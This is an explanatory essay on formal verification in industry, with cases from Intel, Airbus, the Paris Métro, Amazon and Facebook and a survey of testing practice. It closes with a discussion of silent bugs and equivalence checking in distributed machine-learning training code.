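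Producers do pay for their own debugging, but estimates of how much differ widely. The programmers Hoare had in mind thought they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, although companies often kept no official figures. In his 1979 letter, Richard Hill of the market research company A.C. Nielsen cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and enhancing existing systems. Only 17% of that maintenance time, or about 8% of all staff time, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures exclude debugging during the original development. If Hill's figure is closer to the truth, even a free and perfect proof would have saved these organisations little. Much more of the maintenance time went on changes that users had asked for, which a proof of the old requirements would not have prevented.

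Hill also spoke as a customer. He would rather have "a program with two bugs now than a perfect program next year".

For many years Hoare expected that a fatal accident and an expensive lawsuit would eventually change managers' minds about verification, but neither did. When a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded by testing more, which was reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have revealed the problem. Industry became interested in verification because of hackers, whose attacks could shut down business worldwide at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. An error that would otherwise appear once in 5,000 years can cause a loss as soon as an attacker finds out how to trigger it.

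### What practitioners report

People who have used formal methods mostly speak well of them. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock et al., 2009) surveyed 62 industrial projects. Respondents reported better quality in 92% of them, and savings in time and money more often than increases. The survey probably makes the methods look better than they are, because respondents were judging projects they had worked on, and teams that gave up on formal methods had less reason to reply.

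Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, asked 216 people, mainly in Europe and North America, to rate seven obstacles to using formal methods. Respondents considered scaling the methods to large systems the hardest, followed by a lack of skills and education. They were least worried about maintaining proofs after a change. Reusing proofs, choosing good abstractions and getting adequate tools ranked in between. Some respondents added other obstacles, including a shortage of resources and a poor fit with their companies' existing processes.

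These answers come from people sympathetic to formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler recruited through specialist mailing lists and online groups, and 180 of the 216 respondents had already applied formal methods in some field. Personal interest motivated them more than regulators did. Only half had used the methods as practising engineers or consultants, which may be why so few worried about maintenance, since that problem appears when a product has to change over several years. More experienced respondents were more likely to rate scale as a tough problem. Those who planned to use formal methods less in future complained most about the tools.

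For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) asked 130 specialists what held formal methods back in industry. About seven in ten chose engineers' lack of training, the most common answer. Limited academic tools and poor integration with industrial design processes came close behind. The other surveys also put a lack of skills near the top of the list, though specialists who teach the subject may be inclined to blame a lack of teaching. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found their results consistent with those of a British survey by Austin and Parkin, which received 111 replies around 1992. The obstacles had therefore changed little in a quarter of a century, although the tools had improved a great deal.

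Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston examined twelve industrial projects in the early 1990s and later used Rogers's account of how practices spread to explain the slow uptake of formal methods. Full proof does especially poorly on one of his criteria, ease of trial, which was unit testing's greatest strength. Someone new to a proof assistant may need months of study before proving anything useful about real code.

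### The lighter forms that entered daily work

Regehr wrote in 2012 that programmers had not adopted correctness proofs "at all" as a mainstream way to improve software, though they widely used lighter formal methods. These methods require much less of the programmer because, in most cases, someone else has already written the specification and a tool does the reasoning.

*Type systems* spread the furthest. Hoare counted type checking among the triumphs of theoretical research. Language designers deliberately limited what a type can express so that a compiler can check every use of every variable automatically. A programmer who declares that x is a number has written a small specification, and the compiler verifies it each time it compiles the program. Hoare thought no programmer would want to do without this check in large programs that change constantly.

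However, many popular type systems weren't sound. In the comments on Regehr's article, one reader argued that C++'s type checker can't guarantee what it appears to, because a program can treat the same bits first as one type and then as another. Regehr asked whether anyone but theorists cared. The popularity of unsound type systems suggests that most programmers valued a quick check that caught many mistakes, even if it wasn't a proof.

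Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* checks device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware such as printers and graphics cards. Its core is a model checker called SLAM, which Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) describe in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*. Microsoft supplies the rules, including one that a driver must not release a lock it doesn't hold. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SLAM starts with a crude model of the driver and searches it for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it checks whether the real driver could follow that path. If the driver couldn't, SLAM adds the missing detail to the model and searches again.

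Drivers were a good target for two reasons. Thousands of them use the same Windows functions, so Microsoft could write a rule once and apply it to all of them. Microsoft also suffered from other companies' mistakes, because a bad driver could crash the whole computer and customers blamed Windows. How much the tool helped is less clear. Regehr questioned whether Microsoft's analysis tools had measurably improved quality, since testing still caught most of the important bugs. A reader who defended the tools thought model checking had made much less difference than simpler static analysis.

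Facebook's experience with *Infer* shows how much the timing of error reports affects whether programmers fix the errors. Infer is a static analyser that looks for errors such as the use of missing data, which can crash an app. It analyses each procedure separately and summarises what the procedure needs and what it does, so after a change it can reanalyse the affected code without starting again. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019), Infer at first ran overnight on the whole codebase, and the team assigned the errors it found to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the errors it reported.

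The analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same in both cases. But a developer given a list of old errors must stop other work and recall code written months ago, perhaps by someone else. During review, the code is fresh in the author's mind and a colleague is already waiting for corrections. Facebook did not run a controlled experiment, and new errors may be easier to fix than old ones, but a rise from almost nothing to 70% is hard to attribute to that difference alone. Infer used ideas from program proof to find bugs, not to prove Facebook's apps correct, and developers didn't need to know logic to fix the bugs it found.

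Amazon instead asked its engineers to write specifications themselves. They used TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to another, which Lamport created long after his 1979 letter. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, explain that engineers model a design in TLA+ and let a model checker explore its possible behaviours. In DynamoDB, a database service, the checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and the bug had escaped design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing.

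Amazon engineers at every level of seniority learned enough TLA+ to get useful results in two or three weeks. Because many engineers expected formal verification to be impractical, its advocates there spoke of "debugging designs" and described a model as pseudo-code that a computer could test exhaustively. The model took little work to write because it described only the design, which also meant that the model checker could not detect mistakes in the code.

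Ten years later, Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, reported that TLA+ was still valuable but that many engineers found it hard to learn. Amazon's teams had therefore adopted P, a language that describes a system as a set of small machines exchanging messages, which is close to how the engineers already think about their services. They combine P with property-based testing and simulations that inject failures, and reserve full proof for a few critical components, such as Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Modeling has also helped engineers make some services faster. On the Aurora database, they used P to check a shortcut for saving changes that reduced network round trips from two to one and a half.

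## How did strict assurance become normal in safety-critical engineering?

Makers of boilers, processors, aircraft and metro trains came to accept checks far stricter than those of ordinary software. For processors, aircraft and metro trains, engineers came to use formal proof for work they had previously done with tests. The table gives the main differences.

| | What triggered the change | Who demanded it | What the new practice replaced | What made it affordable |
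|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Fatal explosions | Insurers, then state governments | Each maker's own judgement | Insurance premiums and one shared code |
| Intel processors | A division error that cost $475 million | Intel's management | Most testing of one part of the chip | Methods and proofs reused from earlier chips |
| Airbus software | The rising cost of verification | Airbus, with regulators' consent | Unit tests of most functions | Largely automatic proofs that rerun after a change |
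| Paris Métro, line 14 | A plan for driverless trains at short intervals | RATP, the operator | Unit tests | RATP's spending on tools that its suppliers reused |

### Boilers and their insurers

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, and more than a thousand people died. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year and sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured. Since the company had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, it had a reason to look for corroded plates and faulty valves, and it could refuse to insure an owner who ignored its advice.

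Governments moved more slowly. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state introduced legal rules for boilers. Other states began to write their own, so a manufacturer could face different requirements in each. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code, which states and cities gradually wrote into law.

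The code turned "strong enough" into arithmetic. For a cylindrical shell, the highest permitted pressure was

P = S · t · E / (5 · R)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, R the radius of the shell, and E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the solid plate's. The 5 is a safety factor. With steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a half-inch plate, a 30-inch radius and a seam 85% as strong as the plate, P is about 156 pounds per square inch. An inspector could check this limit without knowing how the maker had designed the boiler.

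The margin of five allows for much that engineers don't know about the steel and how people will treat it. Digital logic has no equivalent margin, because a circuit can work correctly for almost every input and still fail on another.

### A division error at Intel

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The chip took intermediate values from a built-in table, and five entries were missing. Intel estimated that an ordinary user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, but customers still wanted correct chips. Intel eventually offered to replace every affected processor and set aside $475 million.

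Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) date Intel's focus on formally verifying arithmetic circuits to this bug. *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019) recounts that management said "don't ever let this happen again" and that Intel began proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic in 1996. It was published on the blog of Cadence, which sells verification tools.

Testing could not have given management that assurance. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible pairs of inputs. Before a chip exists, engineers can only simulate its design, and that is slow. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that a simulation of the whole Core i7 chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. All of Intel's simulation on a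 large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

Intel's engineers instead used *symbolic simulation*, which runs a circuit on variables in place of numbers. For example, suppose a small circuit adds two bits, a and b. An ordinary simulator might run it with a = 1 and b = 1, and output a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1. A symbolic simulator keeps a and b as variables and works out a formula for each output. The carry is "a and b", and the sum bit is "a or b, but not both". If these formulas match the specification, a single run is enough to show that the circuit is correct for all four combinations of inputs.

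An instruction with two 80-bit inputs needs 160 letters, and the formulas can outgrow the computer's memory. When that happened, the engineers split the problem into cases or marked some signals as "unknown". Marking a signal as unknown is safe because any result that holds for it holds whether the signal is 0 or 1. The engineers also broke multiplication and division into smaller steps. Someone had to find an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, wherever a circuit's behaviour depended on earlier operations. The invariant for the Core i7 had about 800 parts.

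The work covered the chip's execution cluster, which carries out calculations, and its more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary operations a processor breaks each instruction into. Intel began with separate teams for testing and proof, then wound down the testing. Engineers still ran basic tests early on and did a moderate amount of stress testing, but they entirely dropped coverage-driven testing, which is usually the main part of the job. In that method, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and generate random inputs until nearly all of them have occurred.

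The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at a time. Kaivola and colleagues call this comparable to a testing team, "perhaps slightly on the high side". Selected proofs ran every night and all of them ran every week, using a fraction of the computing time that simulation would have needed.

Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for sale. Tests of the whole chip had caught two others that the proofs missed. Two of these five bugs were in logic that the team had not finished verifying, and the other three came from incorrect specifications. In one case, the design and its specification both reused material from an earlier project and omitted the same intended change, so the design matched an incorrect specification.

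The people who ran the project wrote this account, and a count of bugs per cluster is not a controlled comparison. The execution cluster was also unusually well suited to symbolic simulation, and Intel had been verifying parts of it for a decade. Still, Intel kept using the method. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive formal verification of these units as standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects over two decades.

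Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof had looked like a poor investment when Intel added it on top of testing. Diligent testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The remaining bugs are in extreme corners of the design, so a little proof finds nothing new and a thorough effort finds only a few. Proving part of a design also saves little testing, because engineers still have to run coverage-driven tests over the proved parts to reach situations that nobody thought to list. Proof became competitive on cost when it replaced coverage-driven testing for the whole cluster.

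The size of the possible loss also helped. At $200,000 per person-year, the rate used earlier for seL4, 20 person-years cost $4 million, less than 1% of what Intel set aside for the division bug. Intel also paid for the bug itself, whereas software companies leave most such losses to their users.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus turned to proof because it wanted the same safety for less money, not because of a comparable disaster. Regulators judge aircraft software by an international standard called DO-178, whose version B dates from 1992. It sets objectives for each stage of development and relies heavily on tests. For the most critical software, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that no deaths were attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements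 in the two decades after version B appeared. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, and aircraft software kept growing.

Unit testing was especially laborious. Engineers read an informal description of each function, worked out test inputs and expected results by hand, and passed them to colleagues for review. In 2002 Airbus began to replace some of these tests with *unit proof*, a form of deductive verification, using a tool called Caveat. The company has used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

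Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give an example based on real aircraft code. A function has to report on a transfer of data. The hardware signals its state with two bits, one for "busy" and one for "error", and the specification has three cases:

- if the busy bit is set, return BUSY
- if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, return ERROR
- if both are clear, return OK

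The function must also read the hardware exactly once, since the bits could change between two readings. An engineer writes this specification during design, before anyone writes the C code, and a tool then tries to prove that the code meets it. Here the proof needs no human help, but four tests would cover every combination of the two bits, so the proof adds little beyond convenience.

Ordinary developers do this work. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) describes three new products that about 60 developers had worked on, each after a 12-day course and with specialists available to help. The developers proved 98.5% of the products' 3,315 C functions and tested the rest. About 10% of the functions needed a handwritten loop invariant, and 2.3% needed someone to guide the tool through part of a proof. Airbus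 has made this process compulsory for all new avionics software it develops itself.

Twelve days is far less than the months a newcomer may need with a proof assistant. Airbus kept the time short by narrowing the task. Its functions are small, the tool proves each one separately, and software generates most of the material around the proof. Developers still found parts of the work hard. Some wrote the code before the specification, and some formal designs took more rework than expected.

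It is less clear how much money Airbus saved. Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figure. *Formalise to automate* reports that verification had reached about 70% of development costs, and that Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but had not yet done so. Brahmi and colleagues were confident of a 50% gain in productivity on two projects but had no definite measurements. They also admit that formal techniques had done little for efficiency until then, partly because designs were still informal and engineers put a lot of effort into preparing inputs for the tools.

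The aircraft maker Dassault offers a clearer estimate. Its engineers had to show that abnormal inputs could not push values in its Falcon jets' flight control software out of their permitted ranges. Doing this by hand took about a person-month for every release. Setting up an automatic analysis also took about a person-month, but the team could then rerun it. Dassault therefore saved no time on the first release but about a person-month on each later one, or about nine person-months over ten releases. However, the analysis replaced manual reasoning, not testing, which Dassault had never used for this purpose.

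### The driverless Métro

RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, wanted trains on its new line 14 to follow each other more closely than human drivers could manage. It judged no existing method mature enough for a driverless train's software, and turned to the B method, a form of what Urban and Miné call design by refinement. Engineers begin with an abstract model and add detail in stages until a computer can run it. The first model might just have a rule that the doors open only when the train is stationary. A later one might use wheel sensors to determine whether the train is stationary. The engineers must then prove that the detailed model never opens the doors when the abstract model's rule forbids it. Each statement they must prove is called a *proof obligation*.

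The safety-critical software for line 14 had more than 110,000 lines of B, which a translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, counted about 27,800 proof obligations, of which about 8% needed human help. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) reports that nobody found a bug in this software after the proofs were complete, either in later tests or in eleven years of service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2009. Lecomte works for ClearSy, the company behind Atelier B, the main tool for the method, but a false claim about a busy public railway would be hard to keep up.

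RATP spent several million euros turning a supplier's internal program into Atelier B. To make sure it could trust the tools, it brought in outside experts to examine the automatic prover, built a second prover to check most of the first one's rules, and set up a committee to prove the remaining rules by hand. Suppliers could then reuse the tools and many of the models. According to Lecomte, a further tool at Siemens reduced the cost of safety-critical software to about that of other software. Suppliers no longer write unit tests where the translator from B to ordinary code is approved.

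The main European standard for railway software, EN 50128, came out in 2001, after line 14 had opened. It strongly recommends formal methods for the most critical software but does not require them. The demand for formal methods on line 14 came from the customer, who would have been held responsible for an accident.

Proof did not protect other projects from bad specifications. Lecomte mentions a metro autopilot that could not stop a train at one platform because of a specification error. In another project, engineers proved a model of a USB device correct, then watched an animation of it and discovered that it broke the USB protocol.

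### What certification credit changes

*Certification credit* is a regulator's acceptance of one kind of evidence in place of another. It changes the calculation for a team considering proof. Without credit, the team has to run all the required tests anyway, so a proof is worth its cost only if it prevents enough losses from bugs that the tests would miss. With credit, the condition becomes

losses from bugs the tests would miss + cost of the tests replaced > cost of the proof

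Suppose the unit tests for a component cost €1 million, a proof costs €800,000, and finding the extra bugs that the proof would catch is worth €100,000. If the team gets no credit for the proof, it still has to pay for the tests, so it spends an extra €800,000 to gain €100,000. If the proof earns credit in place of the tests, the team saves €200,000 on verification and still gains the €100,000.

Airbus's choices fit this calculation. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues wrote in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that every formal technique the company had introduced so far had earned certification credit, although engineers might also use them just to find bugs. Intel had no regulator to satisfy, so its managers could in effect grant the credit themselves.

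Under version B of DO-178, formal methods were only an "alternative method", and Airbus had to negotiate with the authorities over unit proof. Version C, issued in late 2011, came with a formal methods supplement, DO-333, which explains how proof can replace some tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Airbus's experience among the likely reasons for starting work on the supplement, along with growing unease about the limits of testing. Airbus had been using unit proof for about nine years before the standard fully supported it.

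The supplement makes a team earn the credit. With tests, engineers measure how much of the code the tests have run, and a gap may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 sets four other conditions. The team must

- prove every requirement and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send
- show that the requirements specify an output for all possible inputs
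- show that no output depends on data it shouldn't
- review the code for anything that no requirement calls for

The second condition would rule out the first specification of `clamp`, which left the exact result open.

The team must also show that what it proved about the source code holds for the machine code the compiler produces. Airbus at first did this by analysing the compiler's output, but its newer process uses CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct with a proof assistant. Souyris and colleagues expect that DO-178 will always require some tests on real hardware, which also reveal hardware faults.

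Credit can also be a selling point. Smart card makers have to formally verify their security policy to reach certain levels under the security standards for smart cards. Lecomte, who worked on the first such certifications in France, says the companies initially wanted the higher level mainly for marketing.

### Do these cases carry over to faster-moving software?

One objection is that these products are nothing like most software. Line 14 ran on version 1.0 for over a decade. Intel's engineers had two volumes of written specifications for instructions that each new processor must still support. Aircraft makers keep the same software in service for years, so they have plenty of time to recover the cost of a proof. A machine learning team, by contrast, may rewrite its training code several times in a month.

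The objection is strongest where requirements change. Frequent code changes are less of a problem. Intel's designers altered the execution cluster continuously, and nightly proofs caught most of the errors they introduced. Dassault's saving grows with every release, so more frequent releases would increase it, at least until a substantial change to the algorithm forces the experts to revisit the analysis. Proof therefore suits a function that engineers keep making faster without changing its purpose, but it is a poor fit for an experiment if nobody yet knows what the code should do.

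These companies also paid for years of preparation. Intel verified arithmetic circuits for about a decade before it dropped coverage-driven testing, and RATP paid for Atelier B before it had a train running formally proved software. Few teams could do this alone, but they can now use tools that others paid for.

A more serious weakness is that these histories, like the surveys of formal methods, leave out most of the teams that gave up. Engineers from Intel, Airbus, Dassault and ClearSy wrote most of the accounts used here, and they had good reason to publish what worked. The cases show that proof can replace tests in industry, but we can't tell from them how often an attempt succeeds.

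### Who decides what counts as a proof?

At least one failure became public, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes it in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised its design as mathematically proved, but researchers had proved only some of the links between the specification and the circuit. The other links rested on simulation and informal argument. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the chip, sued the ministry over these claims in 1991. Charter went out of business before the case reached trial, so the court never ruled on what counts as a proof.

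MacKenzie uses the dispute to show that "proof" means different things to different groups. Most mathematicians accept an argument that convinces other experts, while people who build proof assistants want a machine to check every step. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, by using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that no person could read through. A specialist in formal verification might object instead to the parts that Appel and Haken had argued by hand.

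Engineers and regulators must also decide whether to trust the tool. RATP wanted a second prover and a committee. Under DO-178B, the authorities approved the proof tool Caveat on the basis of tests in which Airbus ran it on a representative set of cases and checked that it gave the expected results. Intel's engineers turned the assumptions behind their proofs into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, which exposed many assumptions that needed correcting.

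VIPER's buyers and sellers had never agreed on what "proved" covered. DO-333 settles much of this in advance for aircraft software. It defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. An aircraft maker can therefore find out what the authorities will accept before it pays for a proof.

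## How is machine learning code checked now, and what can be proved about it?

At Airbus, proofs replaced unit tests that engineers already had to write. Many machine learning projects have few unit tests, so a proof would be extra work for them. But errors in training code are unusually hard to notice, and for much of this code, a simpler version of the same computation already exists and can serve as the specification.

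### How much of the code has tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,129 deep learning projects on the code-sharing website GitHub and found no unit tests in 68% of them. All the projects used TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, and came from a catalogue of research papers with published code, so researchers probably wrote many of them to support a single paper. The study counted a project as tested if the word "test" appeared in the name or path of a Python file. A file called test.py may only measure a trained model's accuracy, so the true share without unit tests could be higher.

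In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) studied 2,928 larger and better-known Python projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like. Only 33% contained a unit test. In those projects, the tests directly called a median of 6% of the functions, with little difference between machine learning functions and the rest.

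Both figures are probably too low. Sens and colleagues looked only for tests that use unittest, Python's built-in framework, and many programmers prefer pytest. They also left out functions that a test calls only through another function. Of the same projects, 94% contained code to evaluate a model. Developers in this field check the trained network more often than the code that produced it.

Tests are more common in the most popular projects. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (Ali, Riganelli and Mariani, 2024) covers the 100 projects with the most stars for each of three deep learning libraries, not counting tutorials and abandoned projects. Of these 300 projects, 77% had tests, and 43% had tests that exercised the model itself.

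Many projects outside machine learning also lack tests. Ali and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found tests in 62% of more than 20,000 open-source projects of all kinds, but in only 8% of open-source Android apps. A 2024 comparison of 93 machine learning projects with 92 others, by Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, gives a better idea of the difference. Their 2025 paper, *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, reports that in medium-sized projects, tests covered 83% of the code in machine learning and 94% elsewhere. These percentages are far above the 6% that Sens and colleagues report, partly because they measure something else, and probably also because the comparison looked at projects with an established testing routine. Such projects were a minority in 2022, when only 37% of 4,031 machine learning projects used a continuous integration service.

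All these counts date from 2024 or earlier. AI coding tools can now write tests cheaply, so the rates may have risen since.

### Why practitioners test less

Bernardo and colleagues also surveyed 155 people who worked on 47 machine learning projects. They asked what made testing difficult, and in 32 answers participants mentioned that the same code can give different results on different runs. One participant wrote that "usually there's no deterministic expected results".

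Part of this is deliberate randomness, since training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Programmers can remove it by fixing the starting point of the random number generator. Rounding is harder to control because it depends on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware or the software version.

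Tests usually allow for rounding with a tolerance, accepting any answer close enough to the expected one. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that up to a quarter of the checks in deep learning libraries' tests work this way. Because the tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding, the test may miss a small bug.

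Randomness makes the exact result of a whole training run hard to predict, but developers can still test parts of the code. For example, code that splits text into pieces, loads a file of weights or clamps a number to a range has one correct output for a given input.

Other answers in the survey concerned hardware, time and priorities. Some code runs only on GPUs, which a team's continuous integration service may not have. Several participants said that machine learning code is often experimental, that deadlines are short, and that the field rewards new abilities more than code without bugs. Short-lived code may be discarded before its unit tests save as much time as they took to write. Even so, about 63% of participants thought that tests in a machine learning project should cover at least 70% of the code.

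### Errors that leave the loss falling

Errors in training code often cause no crash, so the programmer may not know that anything is wrong. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash.

Wang and colleagues describe a programmer who wanted to predict the results of matches. The network had a single output, z, and the code passed it through *softmax*, a function that turns several outputs into probabilities by dividing e to the power of each output by the sum of all of them. With only one output, the result is

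eᶻ / eᶻ = 1

for every z. The loss is based on the logarithm of this probability, and log 1 = 0. The program therefore reported zero loss and 100% accuracy, whatever the data. It also learned nothing, because a loss that is always zero gives no direction in which to move the weights. A unit test that fed the loss function a wrong prediction and required a loss above zero would have caught the mistake.

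A loss of exactly zero looks suspicious, but more often the loss in faulty code starts high and falls, as it would in correct code. Training adjusts whatever network the code has built to reduce whatever number the code computes as the loss. If part of the network is faulty, changes to the other weights can partly compensate. A falling loss shows that the network is fitting the data it receives, but the data, the network or the updates may still be wrong.

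Wen and colleagues found many such cases in 2026, while checking whether three training frameworks could handle newly released models:

- In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of 32 weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, and then fell.
- In GLM-5.3-Flash, training ignored the marker that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn when to stop. The loss on the rest of the text fell as usual.
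- In one setting, 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed stayed exactly the same, although the loss looked normal.

The last error came from rounding. The framework stored the weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if the program changes a weight there by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value.

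People may not notice a silent error until they evaluate the finished model, after paying for the whole run. Wen and colleagues cite figures from a Microsoft computing platform, where failures during evaluation accounted for 24% of 400 sampled failures but 81% of the GPU time.

### A simpler version as the specification

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers spread the calculation over many. The resulting program is complicated, but its specification is short. It must compute the same function as the program for one device. Proving that it does is called *equivalence checking*. People often make mistakes when they write specifications, as the CLEVER audit showed, but here they don't have to write a new one because the program for one device already exists.

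Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a large network, and there are two basic ways to split it. Take an input x = (1, 2) and a weight matrix W whose rows are (3, 4) and (5, 6). On one device,

xW = (1·3 + 2·5, 1·4 + 2·6) = (13, 16)

Splitting W by columns puts the first column, (3, 5), on device A and the second, (4, 6), on device B. Each device needs all of x. Device A computes 1·3 + 2·5 = 13 and device B computes 1·4 + 2·6 = 16. Joining the two results gives (13, 16).

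Splitting W by rows gives device A the first row and the first entry of x, so it computes 1·(3, 4) = (3, 4). Device B gets the second row and the second entry, and computes 2·(5, 6) = (10, 12). Neither result is right by itself, so the devices have to add them, which again gives (13, 16). Programmers call this addition across devices an *all-reduce*.

If someone forgets the all-reduce, device A continues with (3, 4) and device B with (10, 12). Both results have the right shape, so the program runs, and training adjusts the weights to compensate for the error. Doing the all-reduce twice also raises no error, but it turns the correct sum of (13, 16) into (26, 32) on each device. Wen and colleagues found this bug in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight devices, where certain weights received eight times their correct gradient.

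A unit test with these numbers would expose either mistake. In a real model, however, the multiplication is one of many operations, and the many-device version differs from the one-device version by small rounding errors even when it is correct. Developers often look for the fault by printing intermediate values from both versions and comparing them by hand. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Qian and colleagues (2025) call for comparing the meaning of the two programs instead of their numerical outputs.

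### Proof by formula

TrainVerify (2025) makes this comparison with symbols, much as Intel's symbolic simulation does for circuits. Let x = (a, b), and let the rows of W be (p, q) and (r, s). The first entry of the result on one device is

ap + br

With the split by rows, device A computes ap, device B computes br, and the all-reduce adds them to give ap + br. This matches the formula for the unsplit computation for all values of the letters, so the split is correct for every input and every set of weights. Without the all-reduce, the tool would have to prove that ap = ap + br, which is false whenever b and r are both nonzero.

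TrainVerify turns the operations of both programs into formulas like these and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Because the formulas use letters for the weights, the result still holds after training changes the weights' values.

Full-size matrices are hard to verify. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and solvers struggle when formulas multiply unknowns together. TrainVerify therefore shrinks the matrices before the proof. This is reasonable in the example, since the argument for two entries works just as well for 2,000. According to Zulkifli and colleagues, the method assumes that the operations are linear, and the proof for Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, still took days. They add that TrainVerify needs a detailed record of which piece of each matrix went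 where, which many production frameworks don't keep, and that a failed proof is hard to trace to a line of code. These criticisms come from the makers of a competing tool, but a check that takes days is too slow to run on every change.

### Proof by rewriting

Scalify, the competing tool, applies rules for when two pieces of a calculation are equal instead of relying on a solver. A solver does a lot of unnecessary work here because the one-device and many-device versions of a model are identical over long stretches.

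The framework's own compiler produces a *computational graph* for each of the two programs, which is a diagram of the program's operations and the data that passes between them. Scalify puts both graphs into one *e-graph*, a data structure that groups equal expressions. For example, a rule might state that 2·y equals y + y. If the e-graph contains both, the rule merges their groups, and applying the same operation to either one then counts as giving the same result. Merging never deletes an expression, so the order in which the tool applies the rules doesn't matter. If the final outputs of the two programs end up in the same group, the programs are equivalent.

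For work across devices, Scalify also records how each piece of data relates to the original. In the split by rows, it proceeds roughly like this:

1. The framework reports that each device holds part of x and the matching part of W.
2. A rule for multiplication concludes that each device now has a *partial* result, and that the true result is their sum.
3. A rule for all-reduce concludes that, after the addition, every device has the full result.
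4. The next operation has the same input in both programs, so the comparison can continue.

If the all-reduce is missing, the third step never happens, so the results remain partial and no rule matches them to the full result on one device. Scalify then reports each operation that it couldn't verify even though it had verified the inputs, along with the file and line of code the operation came from.

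Some bugs involve only the arrangement of data. Suppose a model processes two sentences of three words each, A1 A2 A3 and B1 B2 B3, and stores them as A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3. To recover the sentences, a program should cut this list into three pairs and then swap rows and columns. A faulty program might cut it directly into two rows of three:

A1 B1 A2
B2 A3 B3

This table has the right shape, but its rows mix the two sentences. Zulkifli and colleagues describe a real bug of this kind in Transformers NeuronX, Amazon's library for running language models on its own chips. The fix was a small change to one operation, but the bug took a long time to find. Scalify detects such errors by naming each dimension and tracking the names through every rearrangement.

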